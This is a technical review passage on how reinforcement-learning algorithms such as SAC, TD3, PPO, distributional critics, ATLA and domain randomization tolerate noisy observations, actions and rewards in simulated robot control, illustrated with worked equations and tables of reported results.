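The entropy bonus does not reward a policy for being less sensitive to its observations. SAC normally trains on exact observations and uses its mean action in testing. That mean can change steeply with the observation, however random the policy's actions were in training.

This fits the results for the *MSK-Bench* policy that tolerated action noise but not observation noise, and for Raffin and colleagues' SAC agents, which lost performance quickly. But SAC isn't always the most fragile algorithm under observation noise, since it performed best in the bus-control study.

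### Does target-action smoothing explain TD3's results?

Zinebi attributed TD3's lower collapse rate in *ARCUS-H* partly to target-action smoothing. With the smoothing noise written as e, TD3's target is:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)), with a′ = π′(s′) + e

Suppose the value of an action a near the best action a\* is V − c(a − a\*)², where c measures how sharp the peak is. Averaging over the noise e (σ = 0.2) gives about V − 0.04c. A state with V = 10 and a sharp peak (c = 100) then has a value of 6, while a state with V = 9 and a broad peak (c = 5) has a value of 8.8. The critic therefore assigns a higher value to the state where an inexact action does little harm.

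This is a reason to expect robustness to action noise, but *ARCUS-H* measured the gap under observation noise. A wrong reading leads to a wrong action, so smoothing could help if the action error is small. In the earlier example of a steep policy, however, a small reading error changed the action by 0.5, which is already the cut-off of the smoothing noise. Smoothing the critic's target doesn't directly limit how steep the policy is.

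SAC has a form of the same smoothing because its target also averages over random next actions. TD3 fixes the amount of noise, while SAC's policy learns how much to use and may reduce it. Smoothing could still matter if SAC's actions become nearly deterministic, but TD3's use of it isn't enough to explain the gap.

Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, examined a related idea on a simple curve-fitting task. They trained a network to predict a·sin(x), with a drawn at random from 0 to 4, and added Gaussian noise to x. The noise made the network's slopes more stable but biased its predictions, and the bias grew with the noise. A short calculation shows why. Away from the ends of the range, noise of standard deviation σ multiplies a wave sin(kx) by:

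e^(−k²σ²/2)

At σ = 0.2, smoothing leaves a slow wave (k = 1) with 98% of its height and a fast one (k = 10) with 14%, so it removes narrow peaks whether they are false or real.

The curve-fitting task had no agent and no noisy sensor, so it supports the mechanism but not the claim about TD3. A direct test would be to train TD3 with and without smoothing and compare both versions under noise in each channel. None of the comparisons of TD3 and SAC described here included this test. TD3's larger loss in the HalfCheetah test suggests that smoothing doesn't reliably protect training on noisy observations.

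### Distributional critics

An ordinary critic predicts the average return. If a robot is equally likely to fall at once and earn 0 or to stay up and earn 100, the critic predicts 50, a return that never occurs. A distributional critic predicts how likely each return is. C51, the best-known version, divides the range of possible returns into 51 bins and gives each bin a probability. The policy still usually aims for the highest average, so the extra information mainly affects learning.

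Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, argued that such critics learn more stably from noisy readings because their gradients stay bounded. In the simplest case, a critic multiplies the observation by a list of weights w. With a squared-error loss, the gradient with respect to the observation has size:

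|target − prediction| × ‖w‖

If ‖w‖ = 1 and the prediction is 50, a target of 60 gives a gradient of 10 and a target of 1,050 gives a gradient of 1,000. C51 instead compares the target probabilities pᵢ with its predicted probabilities fᵢ, and its gradient is, up to sign:

Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) wᵢ

Sun and colleagues bounded the size of the gradient by the number of bins times the largest weight norm. A tighter bound is possible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Their absolute differences therefore sum to at most 2, so the gradient is at most twice the largest weight norm, however wrong the prediction is. For a deep network, the result also requires a limit on how steeply the earlier layers respond to the observation, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

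C51 also keeps its average prediction within the range of its bins, so its estimates can't grow without limit as those of standard SAC did on quadruped-run. Resets and layer normalization helped on that task too. But because the bins are fixed, C51 can't represent returns outside their range.

Sun and colleagues compared ordinary and distributional critics with noise present during training. CartPole and the video game Breakout have discrete actions, so the ordinary agent there was DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. On Ant and Humanoid Standup it was SAC, and an attacker chose the observation errors within a fixed limit. The quantile critic predicts points that divide the distribution into equally likely parts. The table gives retention in percent:

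| Task | Observation error | Ordinary critic | Quantile critic | C51 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gaussian, σ = 0.05 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
| CartPole | Gaussian, σ = 0.10 | 28.6 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| Breakout | Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 146.5 |
| Breakout | Gaussian, σ = 0.05 | about 0 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| Ant | Attack, ±0.02 | about 0 | – | 74.0 |
| Ant | Attack, ±0.10 | about 0 | – | 20.5 |
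| Humanoid Standup | Attack, ±0.03 | 92.1 | – | 91.8 |
| Humanoid Standup | Attack, ±0.10 | 81.7 | – | 87.1 |

The distributional critics retained more performance in every row except one, where the difference is negligible. The evidence is uneven, with 200 runs on CartPole, three on Breakout and five on the robots. The reported robot results come from attacks, which can do far more damage than random errors of the same size.

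The random-noise experiments also differ from a faulty sensor because they corrupted only the current observation in each critic update, whereas a noisy sensor corrupts the next one too. When Sun and colleagues added noise to both observations, DQN and the quantile agent both converged, and training on Breakout seemed more stable than with noise on only one. This is consistent with their analysis of a linear critic, in which noise on both observations adds no new condition for convergence. DQN's near-total failure on Breakout may therefore overstate how much an agent with a noisy sensor would gain from a distributional critic.

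In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) compared their agent, DecQN, with D4PG, a version of DDPG with a distributional critic. DecQN has no policy network. For each motor, it chooses full torque in either direction or no torque, and its critic averages the separate values of these choices. The comparison used Control Suite tasks with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on either the observations or the rewards. Rewards in these tasks never exceed 1, so the reward noise has a standard deviation of at least 10% of the true reward.

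DecQN performed about as well as D4PG on most of the noisy tasks but clearly worse on Humanoid Walk. Seyde and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder to coordinate motors that have separate values, especially on a task where 21 motors must get the robot up and then make it walk. Adding a C51 critic improved DecQN's performance under both observation noise and reward noise. This version learned Quadruped Run faster than D4PG with observation noise, and it matched or beat D4PG with reward noise. The paper reports learning curves but no table of returns, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

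Comparing DecQN with and without C51 isolates the critic's effect, since nothing else changes. The comparison also suggests that bounded gradients aren't the whole explanation, because plain DecQN still benefited from C51 even though it already uses a Huber loss, which limits the gradient by growing linearly for large errors. Seyde and colleagues point instead to the critic's ability to represent random returns.

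### Distributions of gradients

DDPG and TD3 improve their policies by following the critic's slope, but a critic can predict returns fairly well and still have the wrong slope. An earlier method, MAGE, therefore trains the critic on slopes as well as values, using a learned model of the physics to calculate the slopes. When the next state is random, the correct slope is random too, but MAGE learns only a single slope.

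Debes and Tuytelaars extended the distributional idea to these slopes. Their agent's critic samples the return together with its slope, and the agent's learned model samples next states and rewards. Training moves the critic's samples toward samples calculated one step ahead. To limit overestimation, the agent uses two critics and discards the highest quarter of their samples.

They compared two versions of the agent with MAGE, a variant of TD3 and two ordinary distributional critics on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds each. In one noisy condition, they multiplied all observations in an episode by the same random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which acts like a badly calibrated sensor. In the other, they added Gaussian noise to the robot's positions and velocities, which, like action noise, makes the next state random.

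Without noise, the new agent only matched the other methods. Under each kind of noise, it led on three of the six tasks. Its advantage under faulty calibration was clearest on Ant and Humanoid, and MAGE lost much of its performance on Walker2D and Humanoid. The gap persisted in a smaller test with factors between 0.7 and 1.3.

Training lasted 150,000 steps, or 250,000 on Humanoid, so the results reflect early learning more than the best policy each method could reach. On Humanoid, the version with the stronger theoretical guarantee took about twice as long per step as the TD3 variant.

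Under that guarantee, repeated updates converge if γκ < 1, where κ measures how strongly the physics and the policy amplify small changes. At γ = 0.99, κ has to stay below about 1.01. In Young and Pugeault's tests, small differences in one walking gait grew by about 17% per step, so walking robots may not meet the condition. Debes and Tuytelaars note that when the physics causes the amplification, the only remedy is a lower discount factor, which makes the agent more short-sighted.

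### Learned models under noise

A model-based agent can train on imagined steps from its learned model, so it needs fewer real ones. But each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up. If each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and existing errors grow by 17% per step, the total error is 0.07 after five steps, 0.22 after ten and 1.3 after twenty.

Noise also makes the dynamics model harder to learn. Motor errors cause the same command to have different outcomes, and with little data a network can fit these random differences as if they were physics. The policy then trains on predicted movements that the real robot can't reproduce.

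Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, derived a limit on the resulting loss:

real return ≥ imagined return − (2r_max / (1 − γ)) × Σ γᵗδₜ

Here r_max is the largest possible reward and δₜ is the average model error at step t, measured as the share of probability that the model assigns wrongly. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% at every step, the guarantee only limits the loss to 198 points, although no policy can earn more than 100. It is therefore useless for long imagined sequences, even with a fairly accurate model.

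Their algorithm, masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), uses only the imagined steps that it considers reliable:

1. It trains several networks on the real steps. Each predicts an average outcome and a spread.
2. Starting from real states, it imagines steps with a randomly chosen network.
3. It scores each step by how much that network disagrees with the others.
4. It keeps a fixed share of the steps, those with the lowest scores, and reduces their rewards in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.
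5. It trains SAC on the real steps and the imagined ones it kept.

Using several networks helps separate two causes of uncertainty. Every network should predict a wide spread if the motors are noisy, whereas the networks should disagree with each other if the agent has too little data. If sequences have at most ten steps, half of which are imagined on average, and the error on the imagined steps is at most 1%, the possible loss in the example falls from 198 points to about 10.

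Pan and colleagues compared M2AC with MBPO, an earlier method that usually limits imagined sequences to a few steps. They trained both on HalfCheetah and on three versions of it with action noise of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. MBPO's return after 25,000 steps dropped rapidly as the noise increased, while M2AC's dropped less. On the noisiest version, longer imagined sequences hurt MBPO but could help M2AC.

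The comparison shows that an agent can reduce the harm from a poor model by using it selectively, but not that model-based agents tolerate noise better than model-free ones. Because the comparison comes after only 25,000 steps, it measures how quickly the agents learned with noisy motors, not how much performance a fully trained policy would lose.

### Ensembles of critics and policies

Agents can also use several critics or policies. SUNRISE, a version of SAC described in *HypEMBER*, gives less weight to training steps on which its critics' estimates differ more. To explore during training, it also favors actions with a high estimated value or high uncertainty. The weighting could limit the damage from unreliable targets, but it can't correct errors that all the critics share because they learned from the same noisy rewards.

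Averaging the actions of several policies doesn't remove sensor noise, because they all receive the same wrong reading. A reading error n changes the averaged action by n times the policies' average slope, where a policy's slope is the change in its action per unit change in the reading. Suppose each slope is 1 plus an independent, zero-mean random term with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging nine policies reduces that standard deviation to 1, but the common slope of 1 remains. An ensemble can therefore reduce sharp reactions that vary by chance between policies, but not reactions that all of them have learned.

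*HypEMBER* combines an ensemble with networks that adjust the agent's weights to the physical properties of the system. It trained agents without noise and reported greater robustness to noisy measurements than existing methods. It tested them only on a one-dimensional equation for unstable flow and on steering a particle through swirling currents, so the results may not carry over to walking robots.

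### Simple, repeatable movements

You and colleagues based their reward for predictable movement on total correlation, which compares the entropy H of the individual steps with the entropy of the whole sequence:

total correlation = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_T) − H(x₁, x₂, …, x_T)

Suppose two steps each have two equally likely values, so each has one bit of entropy. If the steps are independent, the pair has two bits of entropy and the total correlation is 0 bits. If the second step always repeats the first, the pair has one bit and the total correlation is 1 bit. A steady gait has a high total correlation because each part of the stride can be predicted from the one before.

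A policy that keeps returning to the same gait may stay closer to states that were common in training. An agent can combine this predictability with SAC's entropy bonus, even though the bonus rewards varied actions. The best evidence that predictability helps is still the modified agent's advantage over SAC on the standing task with action noise. Too much predictability can hurt, since an open-loop controller can't correct a fall.

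### The evidence by component

In this table, "both" means that the noise was present in training and testing.

| Component | Channel | Phase with noise | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Action | Testing | Fewer failures, but a lower clean return | Good on two modified tasks |
| Entropy bonus | Observation | Testing | No consistent protection | Moderate, from comparisons of whole algorithms |
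| Target-action smoothing | Action | Either | Plausible benefit | Theoretical only |
| Target-action smoothing | Observation | Testing | Unclear, although TD3 sometimes beats SAC | Weak, with no test of the component alone |
| Distributional critic | Observation | Training | Smaller losses on most tasks | Moderate for discrete actions, weaker for robots |
| Distributional critic | Reward | Training | DecQN matches or beats D4PG | Limited to one study without numerical returns |
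| Distribution of gradients | Observation scale or physics | Both | Leads on three of six tasks under each noise | Moderate, from one study with ten seeds |
| Selective use of a learned model | Action | Both | Smaller drop than MBPO | Limited to early training on HalfCheetah |
| Ensemble of critics and policies | Observation | Testing | Better results in *HypEMBER* | Weak, because the method combines two components |
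| Total-correlation bonus | Action | Testing | Smaller loss on a standing task | Moderate on that task, unclear on others |

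## Training methods designed for robustness

Most of the components above protect against noise as a side effect. Other methods change the training itself to prepare an agent for errors. Each assumes a particular kind of error, either random or deliberately harmful, in the readings, the commands or the physics. This matters because an agent trained for the worst possible errors may give up return that it would not have lost to random noise.

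### Adding noise during training

The simplest method is to train the agent with the noise wrapper on. This assumes that errors during deployment will have roughly the same distribution as those in training.

Noisy readings penalize sharp reactions. In the two-controller example, they add k²σ² to the variance of the position at every step, an amount that grows with the gain k. Without noise, the best constant gain is 1. With uniform errors of ±0.1 over 1,000 steps, it is about 0.42. Compared with a gain of 1, this lowers the noisy cost from 4.33 to 2.39 but raises the clean cost from 1 to 1.51. Even an agent that learned perfectly while training with this noise would therefore have a worse clean score.

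Noisy readings also disturb the critic, as they did for SAC on quadruped-run. Some methods therefore train on noise-free data and make the policy less sensitive to noise.

### Penalizing sharp reactions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, assumed an attacker that can replace the true observation s with any ŝ in a small set B(s), usually all observations whose readings are within ε of the true ones. They added a penalty to training, the state-adversarial regularizer, that makes the policy act almost the same across B(s).

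For PPO, with μ(s) as the mean action and C as the covariance matrix of its Gaussian policy, the penalty is:

penalty = ½ Σ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The sum is over the states the agent visited, and the maximum is over all ŝ in B(s). Training minimizes PPO's usual loss plus κ times this penalty. For DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, the penalty is proportional to the largest distance between π(s) and π(ŝ).

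In the two-controller example, a reading error of at most ε changes the command by at most kε. With ε = 0.1 and an exploration noise of 0.1, the penalty per state is k²/2, which is 0.5 for the fast controller and 0.02 for the slow one.

The maximum is hard to find because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so the gradient gives no direction to search in. The team solved this in two ways. One method adds random noise to the gradient steps. The other computes an upper bound on how far the network's output can move anywhere in B(s), and penalizes that bound.

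The theory behind the penalty bounds how much an attacker can reduce the policy's value. The bound is the largest distance between the policy's action distributions at s and ŝ, multiplied by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, this multiplier is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. It explains why smoothness should help but gives no practical guarantee.

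In tests on Humanoid, a simulated human body, the penalty raised PPO's return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074. Random errors did far less harm to plain PPO. With uniform noise of ±0.075 on normalized readings, it scored 5,648 on Humanoid, slightly more than its score of 5,271 without noise. It lost 8% of its return on Hopper with the same noise and 3% on Walker2D with ±0.05, so the penalty had little return to recover.

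### Training against a learned adversary

A smooth policy can still follow a risky plan. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. Smoother steering on the narrow bridge doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to choose a different route.

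Training on attacked observations could make an agent robust, but a simple version of this method failed badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO's observations in half of its training steps, the trained agent's return without attacks was only 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2D.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead let the attacker learn alongside the agent. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), works as follows:

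1. Freeze the adversary. The agent acts on the altered observations and updates its policy with PPO.
2. Freeze the agent. The adversary sees the true state, shifts each reading by at most ε and receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed. It also updates with PPO.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

The agent learns from the altered observations, not the true ones. Training its policy and value estimates on the true states gave worse results.

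ATLA assumes small errors chosen, with knowledge of the true state, to do as much harm as possible. On HalfCheetah, a learned adversary limited to errors of ±0.15 lowered a standard PPO agent's return from 7,117 to −660, which means the robot ran backwards.

The method needs about twice as many simulator steps as ordinary training because the adversary requires its own data. Nakanishi and colleagues avoided the extra steps with VALT, a version of SAC. The adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so VALT can use the agent's own critic to find the readings that would do the most harm. One variant, VALT-EPS, trains on a mixture of the worst reading and uniform random noise.

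### Adversarial actions

Action-robust training moves the adversary from the sensors to the motors. In the version that *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) examines, an adversary takes control with probability at most ρ and performs the worst possible action. The agent therefore values a command a as:

(1 − ρ) Q(s, a) + ρ × (lowest Q-value of any action in s)

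Beside the cliff in the earlier example, one of four moves is fatal. With ρ = 0.1, the agent is trained as if it had a 10% chance of falling at each step. If faulty motors replaced 10% of its commands with random moves, the chance would be 2.5%. The agent would therefore stay further from the edge than it needs to for random faults.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) also defines a version in which the adversary interferes at every step. The motors execute a mixture of the two actions:

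executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

If the adversary's action is always mixed in with weight α = 0.1, a command of 0.5 and an adversarial action of −1 make the motor deliver 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. Constant mixing generally requires a randomized policy, whereas a deterministic policy can be optimal if the adversary instead takes over occasionally.

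### Randomized physics

Domain randomization prepares an agent for a robot whose physical properties differ from the simulator's. Before each episode, the simulator draws values for properties such as gravity, limb mass or motor strength from fixed ranges and keeps them until the episode ends. The agent maximizes its average return over these draws, not its return in the worst one.

The method assumes that the real robot's properties lie inside the chosen ranges. It doesn't directly train the agent to handle errors that change at every step, although it may teach a gait with more room for error. A memoryless policy has to compromise between weak and strong motors, but a policy with memory can adapt to the motor it has. In the two-controller example, suppose the motor delivers g times the command, with g fixed for the episode. If the point starts at 1 and the command is −1, it lands at 1 −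 g, so the agent can work out g from an exact reading after one step.

### The worst nearby dynamics

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, replaced the average over possible physics with a worst case. Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) looks for the policy with the highest return, including SAC's entropy bonus, under the most harmful next-state probabilities within a set distance of the normal ones:

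maximize over policies π: min E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + α × entropyₜ)]

The minimum is over all transition rules p with KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ δ for every state and action. Here p₀ is the normal rule, α is the temperature and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The critic's target becomes:

y = E[r] + γ × min E[V(s′)], with the minimum over the same p

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 90% and to a fall worth 0 with probability 10%. The ordinary average is 9. With δ = 0.05, the worst allowed p raises the chance of a fall to about 21%, so the critic uses 7.9.

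Trying every possible p would be hopeless, but the minimum equals a maximum over a single number β:

min E[V(s′)] = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E₀[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βδ }

The average E₀ uses only the normal rule p₀. DR-SAC learns from a fixed dataset and cannot query a simulator, so it trains a generative model on that data to sample next states. One shared function supplies β for all states and actions, which makes training over 80% faster than RFQI, an earlier robust method.

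KL(p ‖ p₀) is infinite if p allows any outcome that p₀ rules out. In an exact simulator, where the next state is a fixed function of state and action, the set therefore contains only the normal rule, p₀, and gives the agent no extra protection. Any protection must come from the spread that the generative model adds to its samples.

Unlike observation noise, action noise fits this kind of uncertainty, at least in principle, because it changes the rule that determines the next state. Cui and colleagues report that, under common disturbances across five tasks, their method earned at best 9.8 times SAC's average reward.

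### What worst-case training costs under random noise

The two-controller example shows how worst-case training can choose the wrong controller. An adversary that can shift readings by up to 0.1 does the most harm by always pushing the point the same way. Over 1,000 steps, the fast controller then loses 10.99 and the slow one 13.15, and no constant gain does better than k = 1. Under random errors of the same size, the slow controller loses less, 3.15 against 4.33. When the errors are in the commands, the fast controller is better by both criteria, but the worst case exaggerates its lead (10.99 against 253, compared with 4.33 against 12.01 under random errors).

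The gap between random and worst-case errors widens with more sensors. If an action depends equally strongly on 17 readings, the worst combination of errors shifts it 17 times as far as one maximum error would. Independent uniform errors partly cancel, so they typically shift it only √(17/3) ≈ 2.4 times as far as one maximum error. For Ant's 111 readings, the figures are 111 and 6.1.

Nakanishi and colleagues give separate results for uniform noise. Each cell shows the clean return, then the return under noise, for the agent with median results among several training runs. Their ATLA agents also used the regularizer, except on Walker2D:

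| Method | HalfCheetah, ±0.15 | Hopper, ±0.075 | Walker2D, ±0.05 | Ant, ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 / 5,674 | 3,018 / 3,122 | 3,895 / 3,953 | 5,628 / 5,586 |
| PPO with regularizer | 5,613 / 5,510 | 3,617 / 3,620 | 4,323 / 4,320 | 5,543 / 5,463 |
| ATLA with PPO | 5,082 / 5,103 | 3,484 / 3,581 | 3,948 / 3,977 | 5,433 / 5,374 |
| SAC | 10,985 / 6,411 | 3,199 / 3,213 | 5,866 / 5,601 | 6,583 / 996 |
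| SAC with regularizer | 6,350 / 6,127 | 3,237 / 3,234 | 5,840 / 5,824 | 6,790 / 6,117 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 5,798 | 3,228 / 3,230 | 5,604 / 5,609 | 6,719 / 6,552 |

Plain PPO lost at most 4% of its return under noise on any task, so robust training could improve it very little. For SAC on Ant, the regularizer cut the loss from 85% to 10% without lowering clean return. On HalfCheetah it cut the loss from 42% to 4% but also lowered clean return by 42%. Comparing only retention would favor the regularized agent on that task, even though plain SAC scored slightly higher under noise.

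The worst-case results for HalfCheetah are very different. Under the strongest attack, SAC scored −51, the regularized version 2,026 and VALT-SOFT 3,584. The comparison between the PPO and SAC families is harder to interpret because PPO trained for several times as many steps and some of its versions had memory, which may have helped them against random noise.

The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues has an even clearer case of overprotection. On HalfCheetah, their regularized PPO kept almost all of its return under uniform noise of ±0.15 but scored only 3,619, while plain PPO lost 23% and still scored 5,486. These scores come from single agents, and such tests don't always repeat well. For a regularized Hopper agent with a clean score of about 3,705, the 2020 paper reports 3,709 under random noise, while the 2021 paper reports 2,710 under random noise with the same limit.

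### Memory as a filter

Memory avoids part of this trade-off, because an agent can average its readings instead of reacting less to each one. A simple filter keeps an estimate m of the position and updates it in two steps:

prediction = m + u

m ← prediction + w × (new reading − prediction)

The filter uses the command u to calculate how far the point should have moved, so old readings stay useful. If the filter starts from the first reading, uses w = 0.2 afterwards and passes its estimate to the fast controller, the total cost with errors of ±0.1 is about 1.38. Without memory, the total cost is 2.39 with the best constant gain. The filter reduces the noise variance to a ninth without slowing the controller.

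A recurrent network can learn such a filter. Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one step to the next. In a small grid world, an attacker that moved the reported position by one cell could keep a memoryless agent from its goal forever, but a controller with only eight memory states earned almost the full reward.

On the robots, memory helped only in combination with suitable training. These are returns under the strongest attack:

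| Task | PPO | PPO with LSTM | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2D | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Adding an LSTM alone made little difference to robustness. In a clean simulator the latest reading is exact, so learning to average readings brings no benefit. The LSTM also lowered PPO's return without attacks, from 4,472 to 2,785 on Walker2D. The table shows robustness to deliberate attacks, so the benefit under random noise could be larger or smaller.

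### RobustRLlib

In October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues released *RobustRLlib*, the broadest comparison of robust training methods. It covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and 6 standard ones. The team trained each with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per setting. Half of the 220 disturbed settings are for algorithms that learn by acting in the simulator (online), and half are for those that learn from a fixed dataset (offline). Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a low reference, usually a random policy, and 100 matches a strong reference, but they can fall below 0 or above 100.

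The robust methods led at all four levels of disturbance, but their average lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Scores in both groups declined as the disturbance became more severe.

This result is only weak evidence about robustness to noise, because none of the 220 settings adds random errors to observations, actions or rewards. All but eight change the physics, for example by scaling gravity or motor strength by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. The other eight use adversarial actions in a maze.

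Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from the algorithms they build on. Offline methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the standard group by 9.8 points, but beat their base algorithm by only 2.5 (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Online methods improved more convincingly on their base algorithms, by 6.6 points (3.8 to 9.6) for those that randomize or disturb the physics and by 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) for those that change the learning objective.

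A second test on Hopper separated the kinds of disturbance, with 22 settings each for online and offline methods. Two online methods stood out:

- ATLA-SA-PPO, which combines ATLA, the state-adversarial regularizer and an LSTM, led for observation and action disturbances.
- DR-SAC led for changed dynamics and for delays between command and execution. In this library the name means SAC with domain randomization, not the algorithm of Cui and colleagues.

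The observation and action tests include uniform noise of ±0.10 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10, but the scores average these results with those from deliberate attacks, and the action score also includes a constant offset. The appendix plots each setting separately but has no table of returns. ATLA-SA-PPO's lead in the scores therefore doesn't show that it leads under random noise alone, and Nakanishi and colleagues' figures remain more useful for that question.

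Both leaders also did well against disturbances they were not designed for. ATLA-SA-PPO trains against wrong readings, yet it also led under wrong actions, possibly because a wrong reading causes a wrong command, so the agent practises recovering from both. Its memory could also help it detect a lasting fault. But both versions of ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the other PPO methods and 1 million for those based on SAC, so longer training may explain part of ATLA-SA-PPO's lead.

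When training and test conditions overlap, a method's stated target can also seem a better guide to its robustness than it is. On the three walking and running robots, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varied by up to 10%. The main comparison changed the same three properties, by exactly 10% at its mildest level. Success in that comparison doesn't show the agent would cope with an unfamiliar fault, although its lead under delays suggests some of its robustness carries over.

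Even the strongest methods performed poorly under combined faults. One Hopper test combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes to the robot, torque noise (σ = 0.06) and command delays of one or two steps. ATLA-SA-PPO and the best offline method both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Return alone could also be misleading. In a robot-arm test, PPO with domain randomization matched the best method at opening a drawer (99.6% success) but exceeded its allowance for joint strain in every episode.

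### Training with the noise expected in use

In principle, training with the expected noise should work best, because the best policy for a noisy task does at least as well on that task as any policy from clean training. If a clean-trained agent does better under noise, the agent trained with noise must have failed to find a good enough policy. This happens in practice. Noisy training helped PPO on HalfCheetah but hurt it on the pendulum tasks, and it ruined learning in Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole test.

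In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found the same in games. They built 60 variations of PacMan, Pong and Breakout on small grids. In the noisy variations, they added Gaussian noise to the table of transition probabilities, so a game could occasionally jump to a position its rules normally exclude. They tested agents in a noisy game, comparing those trained in it with those trained in the normal game. Each result averages 500 agents trained for 1,000 episodes.

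The clean-trained agents did better in many of the variations, at both low and high noise. They also did better in some games that had changed rules instead of random noise, such as PacMan with teleporting ghosts. Each result used 500 agents, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but even very small differences count as statistically significant.

Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. Clean training worked well when both groups of agents had tried similar actions in the same states. It did worse when the noisy game led agents to situations the clean-trained ones had never encountered. But the paper also reports positive correlations (0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong) between the difference in exploration and the clean-trained agents' advantage, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts unless a sign is wrong.

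The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to continuous control. The main experiments used Q-learning and SARSA with a table that stored a separate value for each state and action. A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so its networks have to generalize between states, and errors in one estimate can spread to others. The agents in the games also saw their true state, so the noise resembles action noise or random physics, and the study doesn't test wrong observations. Even in continuous control, though, training noise can hinder learning more than it helps prepare the agent.

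Exposing an agent to adversarial observations only part of the time may be a reasonable compromise. Nakanishi and colleagues found that one VALT agent failed on Ant when all its observations during data collection were adversarial, but that an equal mix of exact and adversarial observations generally worked well. On HalfCheetah, they could use adversarial observations throughout.

Whether to train with noise also depends on where the noise occurs. Agents only need to train with noise in observations or actions, since a trained policy doesn't use rewards. Memory gives an agent a way to benefit from training with noisy observations. For both observation and action noise, the safest procedure is to train some agents with the expected noise and some without, then test both groups under that noise.
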